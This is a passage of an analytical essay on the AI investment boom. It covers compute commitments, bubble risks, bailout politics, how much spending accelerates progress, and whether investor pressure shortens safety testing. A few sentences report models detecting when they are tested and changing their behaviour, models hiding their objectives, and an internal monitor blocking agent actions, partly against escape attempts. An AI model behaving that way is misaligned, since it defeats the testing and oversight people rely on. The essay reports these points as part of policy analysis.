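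At that quarter's growth rate, Anthropic's revenue would triple in nine months. If revenue stopped growing, these commitments alone would exceed it by nearly $50 billion a year. Anthropic's cash could cover that shortfall for a while, so stalled growth would hurt shareholders well before it bankrupted the company.

### OpenAI is the weaker case

OpenAI has promised to buy around $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, about as much as Anthropic, but it loses far more money on less revenue, according to Hindustan Times. If all $750 billion is still to be paid, OpenAI will have to spend an average of more than $180 billion a year, while its annualised revenue has stalled at $50 billion.

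OpenAI has not published full accounts, but Microsoft's accounts give some indication of its losses. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. Microsoft owned a little over a quarter of the company, which suggests that OpenAI lost roughly $10 billion that quarter. These figures are now more than a year old.

OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September, then stopped growing later in the autumn, largely because customers were less impressed with GPT-6.2. This cause is also worrying for investors, because it means that a company with fixed bills for years ahead can evidently stop growing because of one disappointing model.

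When news of the stall reached the stock market on December 4, shares in SoftBank fell by as much as 10%. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, lost more than 5%, and the compute rental company CoreWeave lost 7.5%, according to CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává*. The Nasdaq had already had its worst November since 2008, and Nvidia's shares had fallen 25.5% that month, though a scandal over its chief executive probably explains part of that fall.

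A real shortfall would spread much further through the same links. If OpenAI cut its orders, its suppliers would lose expected revenue, its investors would have to write down their stakes, and lenders would hold debts secured on chips that fewer people wanted. The European Central Bank worries that losses could spread from shares to bonds in this way. It considers euro area banks well placed to absorb a shock but is less confident about investment funds and other lenders.

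### The reply from revenue

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up about 1,200% from a year earlier. The number of customers paying it at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Few companies in earlier bubbles grew like this, and many internet companies of the late 1990s had hardly any sales. Circular deals cannot explain this growth, since they mainly inflate the suppliers' revenue. Anthropic has also repeatedly had more demand than its compute could serve.

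Part of the demand could still be fragile. Some customers may be startups spending venture capital, which would become scarce in a crash. Two customers accounted for a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, although the company has since become less dependent on its largest customers.

A company can grow quickly and still be a bad investment if its shares cost too much. Amazon's yearly sales nearly doubled between 1999 and 2001, while its shares lost more than 90% of their value. Revenue growth is good evidence that people want AI, but it does little to show that Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion.

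The bubble view is most convincing about valuations, and it gives little reason to doubt what the models can do. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and it would write code just as well if share prices halved.

### What the telecoms crash left behind

In the late 1990s American telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre because they expected internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. Lucent and Nortel, which made network equipment, lent customers the money to buy it, much as Broadcom is doing now. When the customers failed, the equipment makers lost the loans and future sales. Lucent's shares fell by more than 95%, and in 2002 the telecoms company WorldCom filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

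The original investors lost their money, although they had been broadly right about the technology. The fibre stayed in the ground, and new owners bought networks for a fraction of what they had cost to build. The cheap capacity later helped make online video possible.

If the AI boom collapsed, it would leave behind different assets from fibre. Fibre works for decades, whereas an AI chip may be uncompetitive within several years, and Anthropic's leases from Broadcom run for only five years. The buildings and power connections would last longer, as would the trained models, which a buyer could copy at almost no cost.

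### What a crash would change

A crash would make compute grow more slowly. Anthropic warns that its suppliers may fail to deliver the capacity it has ordered if they cannot borrow to buy chips. The slowdown would bring some relief to people who fear a race, but perhaps not much. In Gan's model, halving every company's compute delays the end of the takeoff period by only about four months. Google and Meta could also keep spending from their own profits and buy failed rivals' equipment cheaply.

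A crash would further weaken the view that commercial success pays for safety. A careful company would have less money for safety research but the same bills, so holding back a model would cost it more. Investors who want light rules could reasonably answer that people who make bad bets lose money in a crash without regulators stepping in, provided that the losses don't spread to others.

Legislators might find it easier to act against companies that were no longer so rich. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and promise to investigate AI companies. But a financial crash tends to produce financial rules. Congress answered the 2008 crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act, and after an AI crash it might regulate data centre debt but not model testing. It might also hesitate to burden an industry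 on which many people's savings and jobs depended.

### The bailout question

On October 29, 2026, the Democratic representatives Maxine Waters and Greg Casar introduced a House resolution against rescuing AI companies. According to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, it would have Congress refuse extra money or "exceptional regulatory support" to companies and lenders that fail because of AI, and help harmed Americans instead. It opposes emergency lending, capital injections and golden parachutes for executives. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). The White House has also ruled out a bailout, Quartz reports.

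The House resolution would not be binding, and promises to refuse a rescue are hard to keep in a crisis. On September 29, 2008, the House voted down a $700 billion rescue of the banks. Share prices plunged, and four days later the House passed an amended version. Lenders who remember this may expect a rescue despite any resolution, and so lend more freely than they should.

In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's term "covert bailout" for looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competition that props up a struggling business. They apply it to a bill the Senate passed in November that would write many of the industry's preferred energy policies into law and help companies build data centres. They also cite a White House request that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents.

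Their definition is too broad if it counts every favourable rule as a rescue, and faster permits may be good policy for other reasons. The liability limits fit the definition better, because they would shift the cost of AI-driven hacks from developers to victims. In a crash, companies would probably find it easier to win such concessions than to get money from Congress, because the concessions require no public spending and attract less attention.

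## Does more money make AI advance faster?

The argument that investment fuels a race depends on money speeding up AI, and Anthropic's defence of its own growth depends on companies needing a great deal of money to stay at the frontier. Both premises are broadly right, but spending explains less of the recent progress than the size of the funding rounds suggests, and part of the money only raises the price of chips.

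### Where a dollar goes

Frontier companies spend most of their money on compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion (70%) on compute (reprinted in Awesome Capital, 2026). Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), spent at least 57% of their money on compute. The rest goes to staff, data and ordinary business costs, which Epoch AI cannot separate for Anthropic.

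A company uses compute to serve customers, run experiments, generate artificial training data and train models, some of which it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research compute used for the final training runs of released models.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs | Cost of those runs |
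|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% | about $480m |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% | about $32m |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% | about $27m |

The estimates are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume what the companies paid for chips and how efficiently they used them. Excluding one family of its models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%.

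These figures come from different companies and years, but they give a rough idea of how a company like Anthropic spends a dollar. About 30 cents goes on everything except compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about two and a half times as much on compute for research, training and its own use of Claude as on compute for serving customers. At that ratio, 20 of the remaining 70 cents go on serving customers and 50 on research, training and internal use. If a tenth of those 50 cents pays for final training runs, as at OpenAI, then 5 cents goes on producing the finished model and most of the other 45 on working out how to build it.

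Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

### How much of the progress comes from spending

Researchers often measure progress in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the operations, every operation counts double. Effective compute grows for three reasons, which multiply:

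growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar × algorithmic progress.

The number of computing operations a dollar buys has been growing by a factor of about 1.3 a year as chips improve, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three that range from just under threefold to about fourfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined many benchmarks into one scale of capability to compare models that had never been tested on the same ones, then estimated how much less compute newer models needed to reach a given point on the scale.

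Because the three factors multiply, counting doublings is the fair way to compare them. Fourfold growth in spending is two doublings, 1.3-fold growth is 0.38 of a doubling, and sixfold growth is 2.58. A company with all three gets 4.96 doublings a year, of which 2, or 40%, come from spending.

| Growth in spending | Operations per dollar | Algorithmic progress | Effective compute | Share due to spending |
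|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× (Anthropic) | 1.3× | 6× | 31× | 40% |
| 3× (OpenAI) | 1.3× | 6× | 23× | 35% |
| 4× (Anthropic) | 1.3× | 3× | 16× | 50% |
| 2× | 1.3× | 6× | 16× | 25% |
| None | 1.3× | 6× | 8× | 0% |

With these inputs, spending accounts for between a third and a half of the growth at the two leading companies, and about a quarter at a company that only doubles its spending each year. *My picture of the present in AI* reaches a similar result by estimating the share due to algorithmic progress instead, which it puts at perhaps 60% or 80% of all AI progress.

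The calculation assumes that companies keep dividing their compute between research and customers in the same proportion. If customers take a growing share, research spending rises more slowly than total spending.

### Better models without bigger training runs

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gives algorithms even more credit, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

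Kaplan also compared models' pretraining loss with their overall capability. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
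| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss hardly changed, because OpenAI had learned to improve models with reinforcement learning after pretraining. GPT-4.5, which had much better pretraining, gained only 10 points over GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, but a company that had spent all its new money on larger pretraining runs would have fallen behind.

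Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that "most" models in Kaplan's statement about 10²⁶ operations need not include the largest ones. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's biggest models took several times that many.

Anthropic's spending on compute could quadruple while most of its training runs stayed modest, because final runs account for so little of that spending. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

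### Money also buys better methods

The effective-compute calculation treats algorithmic progress as separate from spending, but researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

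Labour includes work by AI as well as by people. Doubling compute alone makes progress 37% faster (2^0.45 = 1.37), and doubling labour alone makes it 46% faster. Gan's square-root rule implies similar diminishing returns to compute.

Suppose a company's methods improve sixfold a year, and it halves its compute for experiments but keeps the same labour. Progress slows to 73% of its previous speed, because 0.5^0.45 = 0.73. The methods then improve 6^0.73-fold a year, or about 3.7-fold. Some of the progress attributed to algorithms in the first calculation therefore depends on investors' money.

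Tadepalli uses this to reinterpret METR's finding that Anthropic's research has sped up. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. But when AI helps researchers produce ideas faster, the company has good reason to buy more compute to test them. Once Tadepalli counts that extra compute separately, AI's share falls below half. The exponents are uncertain, but Tadepalli says the result does not depend on their exact values.

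Many useful innovations, however, have needed little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. About half could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Among the innovations that needed substantial compute, the requirement doubled every year. Money therefore matters more for these innovations, and its importance to them is growing.

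An idea that costs little to develop may also need expensive hardware before it brings much benefit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. With about 10¹⁵ operations of training, switching to the Transformer helped as much as using six times the compute. With 10¹⁷ operations, it helped as much as using 28 times the compute, and the researchers extrapolated to about 91 times at the scale its inventors used in 2017. Without funding for larger training runs, the Transformer would have looked much less important.

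This effect may be smaller for recent progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that companies probably compare their methods every few months, when the scale of training has barely changed, so growing scale contributes little to the gains they measure. Davidson is guessing about what companies do internally and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

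Money can now also buy research labour in the form of AI agents. A company cannot double its number of excellent researchers in a year, but it can run twice as many agents if it has the chips. Infobae reports that Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work since August 2026 and plays some part in more than 90% of it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has lately been doubling about every month.

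### What earlier venture money did for innovation

Economists have long tried to determine whether venture capital causes innovation. This is difficult because investors put money where good ideas already exist, so patents and funding would rise together even if the funding had no effect.

Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, compared patenting across 20 manufacturing industries from 1965 to 1992. To separate the effect of venture money from the effect of better opportunities, they used a 1979 rule change that was unrelated to new ideas. The US Department of Labor clarified that pension funds could put some of their money into venture capital without breaching their duty to invest prudently. Much more money then became available, and it mattered most in industries where venture investors were already active.

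"Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation", a 2000 paper by Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner, estimated that a dollar of venture capital produced about three times as many patents as a dollar of ordinary corporate research. Venture capital amounted to less than 3% of corporate research spending between 1983 and 1992 but may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovation. Patents from venture-backed firms were also cited more often, which suggests that the higher patent count did not come simply from patenting trivial ideas.

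*Venture Capital and Innovation: Which Is First?* (Hirukawa and Ueda, 2011) found that productivity growth in American manufacturing often came before venture investment. It found little evidence that investment came before innovation.

*Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) tests whether venture money is less useful in boom years, when investors may become careless. It covers more than 12,000 startups that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2004. Startups funded in busier periods were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that reached the stock market had higher valuations, more patents and more citations than listed companies funded in quieter periods. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that plentiful capital lets investors try stranger ideas, since a promising startup can more easily find money for its next round.

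Research on AI mostly covers companies that use it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) tracked American firms' hiring of AI specialists from 2010 to 2018. Firms that increased their AI staff more grew faster and developed more new products. If a firm was one standard deviation ahead in AI hiring, its sales grew about 20% more over the period. The data end four years before ChatGPT and cannot show what effect another $10 billion would have at OpenAI.

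These results apply best to small AI startups. An extra $15 million can create a company that would not otherwise exist, and several such companies will try ideas that a large firm would have ignored. The threefold advantage should not be applied to a $122 billion round, most of which comes from large corporations and pays for the same kind of computing as the previous round. Patents are also a poor measure of progress at the frontier, where companies keep many of their best methods secret. The effective-compute figures are better evidence there, despite their uncertainties.

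### When there is not enough to buy

Money speeds up AI only if the company can turn it into something useful. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that a good part of American government research spending went into higher pay for scientists, because their number could not rise quickly. Earlier studies may have overstated the effect of that spending by 30% to 50%.

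*Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) reports that Anthropic took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 because strong demand had forced it to buy computing hardware at a premium. The charge is about half of what Epoch estimates Anthropic spent on compute in total that quarter. Paying the premium got Anthropic hardware that another buyer might otherwise have bought, but it did not by itself increase the supply of chips.

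Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the large cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, but that this was still not enough to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can process is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold.

Several parts of the supply chain are hard to expand quickly. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Electricity was only 2% to 6% of the cost of developing the frontier models studied in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). A company could easily afford to pay more for electricity, but getting it at all is difficult. The typical American power project that began operating in 2023 did so nearly five years after its developer applied to connect it to the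 grid, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024).

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's data centre plans to argue that financing is unlikely to be the first constraint on compute. If so, another $10 billion for one company in 2026 mainly changed who got the chips. Over several years, extra investment also increases the supply of chips, because high prices lead manufacturers to build factories.

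The leading AI companies have so far expanded their computing power faster than the world's supply has grown, by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used roughly 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 25% and their combined compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would be 40% after one year, 64% after two and over 100% after three. They therefore cannot keep up that pace for three years, however much investors offer them, unless chip production speeds up.

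### What a tenth of the compute can do

Companies with far less money stay close to the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Yet in October 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, matched the cybersecurity abilities of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

The effective-compute calculation helps explain this. If effective compute at the frontier grows 31-fold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods is only about eight months behind (log 10 ÷ log 31 = 0.67 of a year).

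Followers also learn from leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese companies train on the output of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and pick up ideas from publications and gossip. It puts China six to seven months behind the US and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without this help.

Investors in a frontier company therefore also pay for part of its rivals' research. Their money gives the company a short lead and speeds up the competitors that follow it. This makes it more likely that investment accelerates the whole field, and less likely that a company's funding round will secure its dominance.

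### If investment stopped growing

The effect of a spending cut depends on whether spending drops once or stops growing for good. With effective compute growing 31-fold a year, a company that suddenly lost half its compute would fall back by one doubling, or about two and a half months, if it then kept growing at the same rate. This simple estimate leaves out the damage to the company's experiments. ChinaTalk similarly argues that American companies would lose less ground than one might expect if they gave up a large share of their compute.

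A permanent end to spending growth would slow AI much more. If Anthropic's spending stayed flat while chips and algorithms improved as before, its effective compute would grow eightfold a year instead of 31-fold. Measured in doublings per year, that is 60% of the old pace. If algorithmic progress is only threefold a year, the pace falls to half. Both figures are probably too high for the longer run, since algorithmic progress would also slow once experiments stopped getting bigger.

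*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) shows how the difference builds up. When a company spends the same amount every year and its efficiency doubles *β* times a year, the effective compute it has added after *t* years is

(2^(*βt*) − 1) / (*β* × ln 2),

measured in years of computing at the starting efficiency. At an older estimate of one doubling every 16 months, *β* is 0.75, and four years of constant spending provide 13.5 years' worth. Without any gains in efficiency they would provide 4. If spending also quadrupled every year, *β* would in effect be 2.75 and the total would exceed 1,000.

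In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast how slower growth in compute would affect what AI can do. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The researchers assume that growth in compute also drives algorithmic progress, and derive from this that time horizons lengthen in proportion to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows more slowly than before, they forecast that AI able to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

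Seven years is a long delay for a slowdown in which compute still grows, and it depends on the model's assumption that AI research can't speed itself up without more compute. That assumption looks weaker now. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks progress could accelerate even if training runs hardly grow, because AI is taking over more of the work on algorithms.

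AI that takes over research would still need chips and experiments to test its ideas, so flat investment would slow it too. The forecasts differ mainly over how well clever researchers, human or AI, can make up for experiments they cannot afford. If they can do so fairly well, an end to investment growth would delay the most capable AI by a year or two. If they can't, the delay could be closer to the seven years that Whitfill and colleagues found.

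## Do investors' expectations shorten testing and squeeze safety spending?

Investors' money speeds up AI, and it could also make AI less safe if investors' hopes for growth push companies to test less or neglect safety research. Anthropic has a reason to hurry, since more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. The article doesn't make clear whether this figure comes from the prospectus, so it should be treated with some caution. But *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors much the same thing without giving a number. The company said that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying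 at the frontier.

### What a delay costs

The 80% figure overstates what Anthropic would lose by waiting. Most people who use the newest Claude would otherwise have paid for the one before it. A delay costs the company only the extra sales the new model would have brought, plus any customers who leave for a rival in the meantime.

Revenue growth gives a rough idea of the pressure to shorten testing. *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that Anthropic's revenue grew 88% month over month in February 2026 but only 4% in September. The company earned about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter, so a delay that stopped growth for one month would cost about $230 million at September's rate. At February's rate, it would cost almost a full month's revenue.

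Customer losses are harder to predict. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, so customers can cut their spending immediately. Meta and Microsoft, which spent billions of dollars on its models, have been pushing staff towards in-house tools, and daily use of OpenAI's rival coding tool rose tenfold between early August and late October, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026).

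Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve any launch. If, in a bad case, such a delay cost Anthropic a fifth of a quarter's revenue, it would lose about $3.4 billion, or less than 2% of the cash and short-term investments it had after its listing. Anthropic can afford to wait, so the pressure must come from what lenders, shareholders and rivals might do next.

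The clearest pressure from a financier comes from the Broadcom loan described earlier, whose interest rate rises if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions. On the full amount, the higher rate would cost another $1.7 billion a year. One late model might not trigger the increase, but the loan penalises lower sales, whatever the reason.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic acknowledges the conflict in its prospectus. It warns that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, and that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" (The Business Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*, 2026). It also warns that its models may improve faster than its ability to make them safe, partly because AI now speeds up its research (*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the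 test*, 2026). Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

Companies list risks in a prospectus mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning that something may happen is weak evidence that it is happening. The tone is more informative, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that is right, Anthropic expects investors to dislike such sacrifices.

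Investors also have a reason to want caution. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. But the whole industry would share that damage, while the company that launches first keeps the extra sales.

### A race game with volunteers

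Most research on AI races consists of models like Gan's, and experiments with people are rare. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran one, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and analysed the choices of 338 volunteers recruited online. Each volunteer played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player also earned points:

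| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

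Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. If both players always choose Safe, each gets 9 points from the rounds plus half the prize, for a total of 59. If one player chooses Unsafe just once while the other always chooses Safe, that is enough to win the race. The winner gets 110.4 points but has a 10% chance of losing them, so the average payoff is 99.4. The other player gets 8.6.

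Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. This may be partly because a single Unsafe round in the example is worth 103 points at 60%, hardly more than at 90%. Players who liked risk, as measured by a separate task, weren't significantly more likely to choose Unsafe either.

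The clearest of the other patterns was that players copied their rivals. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The finding in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had last chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

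Companies could be more careful than these volunteers because they have safety staff and lawyers, and reputations to protect. But they could also be less careful, because a company that causes a catastrophe passes most of the harm on to others, whereas a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment had no version without a rival, so it cannot show how much competition itself affects risk-taking.

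The game also had no investors. A useful follow-up would give players who fall behind less money to spend in the next round, as happens to companies that disappoint their investors. If those players took more risks than players who were equally far behind but had secure funding, that would be direct evidence that investor pressure increases risk-taking.

### How long companies test

In the best-known case of shortened testing, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). OpenAI had announced its $40 billion funding round the month before, but it also faced new competition from DeepSeek, which had surprised the industry in January. The timing is therefore as consistent with pressure from competitors as with pressure from investors.

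Anthropic, by contrast, extended its testing under similar pressure. In February 2025 its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He postponed the launch, and the team spent almost a week on further tests before concluding that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg. Amodei called the decision painful. It shows that a company can delay a launch for testing during a funding round, although this delay was short.

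Three months later, in May 2025, Anthropic was less strict with itself. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude 4 Opus under ASL-3 protections without fully meeting its 2023 promise to define the next safety level, ASL-4, before reaching ASL-3. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy and that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. That is true, but the 2023 policy had also promised detailed tests for warning signs.

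For 2026 there is better public information about release dates than about days of testing. Leaving aside releases that the US government limited, these are the main cases:

| When | Commercial situation | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic had a lead of several months | Held back its Mythos model |
| September 22 | OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic released Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's call to slow down |
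| Late September | OpenAI had put off its listing to 2027 and was seeking private money | Held back a new model after poor results in safety tests |
| November 9 | Anthropic was ten days from its listing | Released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives the Anthropic dates, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports OpenAI's decision.

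The two Anthropic releases came only 48 days apart, but this does not prove that testing was short, because the company works on several models at once. The table also contains two substantial holds, one of them by OpenAI, the company with the worse record in 2025. These holds show that commercial pressure does not always prevent a delay.

The number of days spent on testing is a crude measure of its thoroughness, because automated tests can cover in hours what once took people weeks. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which Anthropic calls a significant limitation on its ability to assess safety, so another month of the same tests might reveal little. Mowshowitz points out in the reply to Amodei's second essay that every major company already tests its models before release, and doubts whether the results have enough influence to stop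 a release.

A company can also fall behind on testing without cutting it, if its models start to improve faster. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as a year ago. If so, a testing period of the same length has to cover about twice as much new capability.

### What companies spend on safety

The most useful figure on safety spending is still from Anthropic, which devoted 6% of its AI research compute to safety in one week of July 2026. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic classed work as capability research if it served safety and capability equally, so these are conservative estimates of safety's share, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

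Even 6% is a lot of money. If that share was typical of the first half of the year, Anthropic spent roughly $350 million on safety compute in those six months, more than Canada and Germany together had committed to Bengio's LawZero at last count. Anthropic would not have had that money without investors and customers.

Safety spending can grow even as its share of the total shrinks. Suppose a company's research compute quadruples in a year and safety's share falls from 10% to 6%. Safety research then gets 2.4 times as much compute, and capability research gets about 4.2 times as much. The first number supports the view that commercial success pays for safety, while the second supports fears of a race. The second seems more relevant to me because stronger models need more safety work, though nobody knows how much more.

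One week cannot show whether Anthropic's share is rising or falling. Measuring compute also leaves out staff, and some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips, as Anthropic says, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). The draft prospectus that Wang and Soni describe gives no figure for safety spending. It calls safety work "resource-intensive" and says the company has to divide limited funds between compute, expensive researchers and safety. Other companies could publish similar measurements, but there is no standard method, so a reported 6% at one company and 10% at another might mean the same thing.

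The deeper problem is that much safety work also improves the product. If Anthropic trains a coding agent not to delete files without permission, it reduces the danger from disobedient AI and makes a product customers would pay for. Its monitoring system is another example. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any time, and the system blocked over 21,000 actions, or one in 47,000 of the agents' more than a billion decisions. Some of this is ordinary computer security and some of it guards against a model that tries to escape control, so an accountant could reasonably put the cost under either heading.

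Research on whether a model conceals its aims is easier to classify as safety work, and commercial pressure probably squeezes it first. Customers rarely notice it. Rivals can also use the results once they are published, so each company has a reason to let another pay for the research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists this incentive as a cause of too little safety research, separate from the race for customers. The incentive would remain even if companies had very patient investors.

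In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received close to 20%.

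The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because if a company's compute triples every year, 20% of what it has today equals about 2% of what it has two years later. OpenAI failed to keep it even so, before any of the giant funding rounds that began in October 2024. Microsoft had already invested billions, so investors may have played some part, but Leike's complaint was about products.

### The November delay

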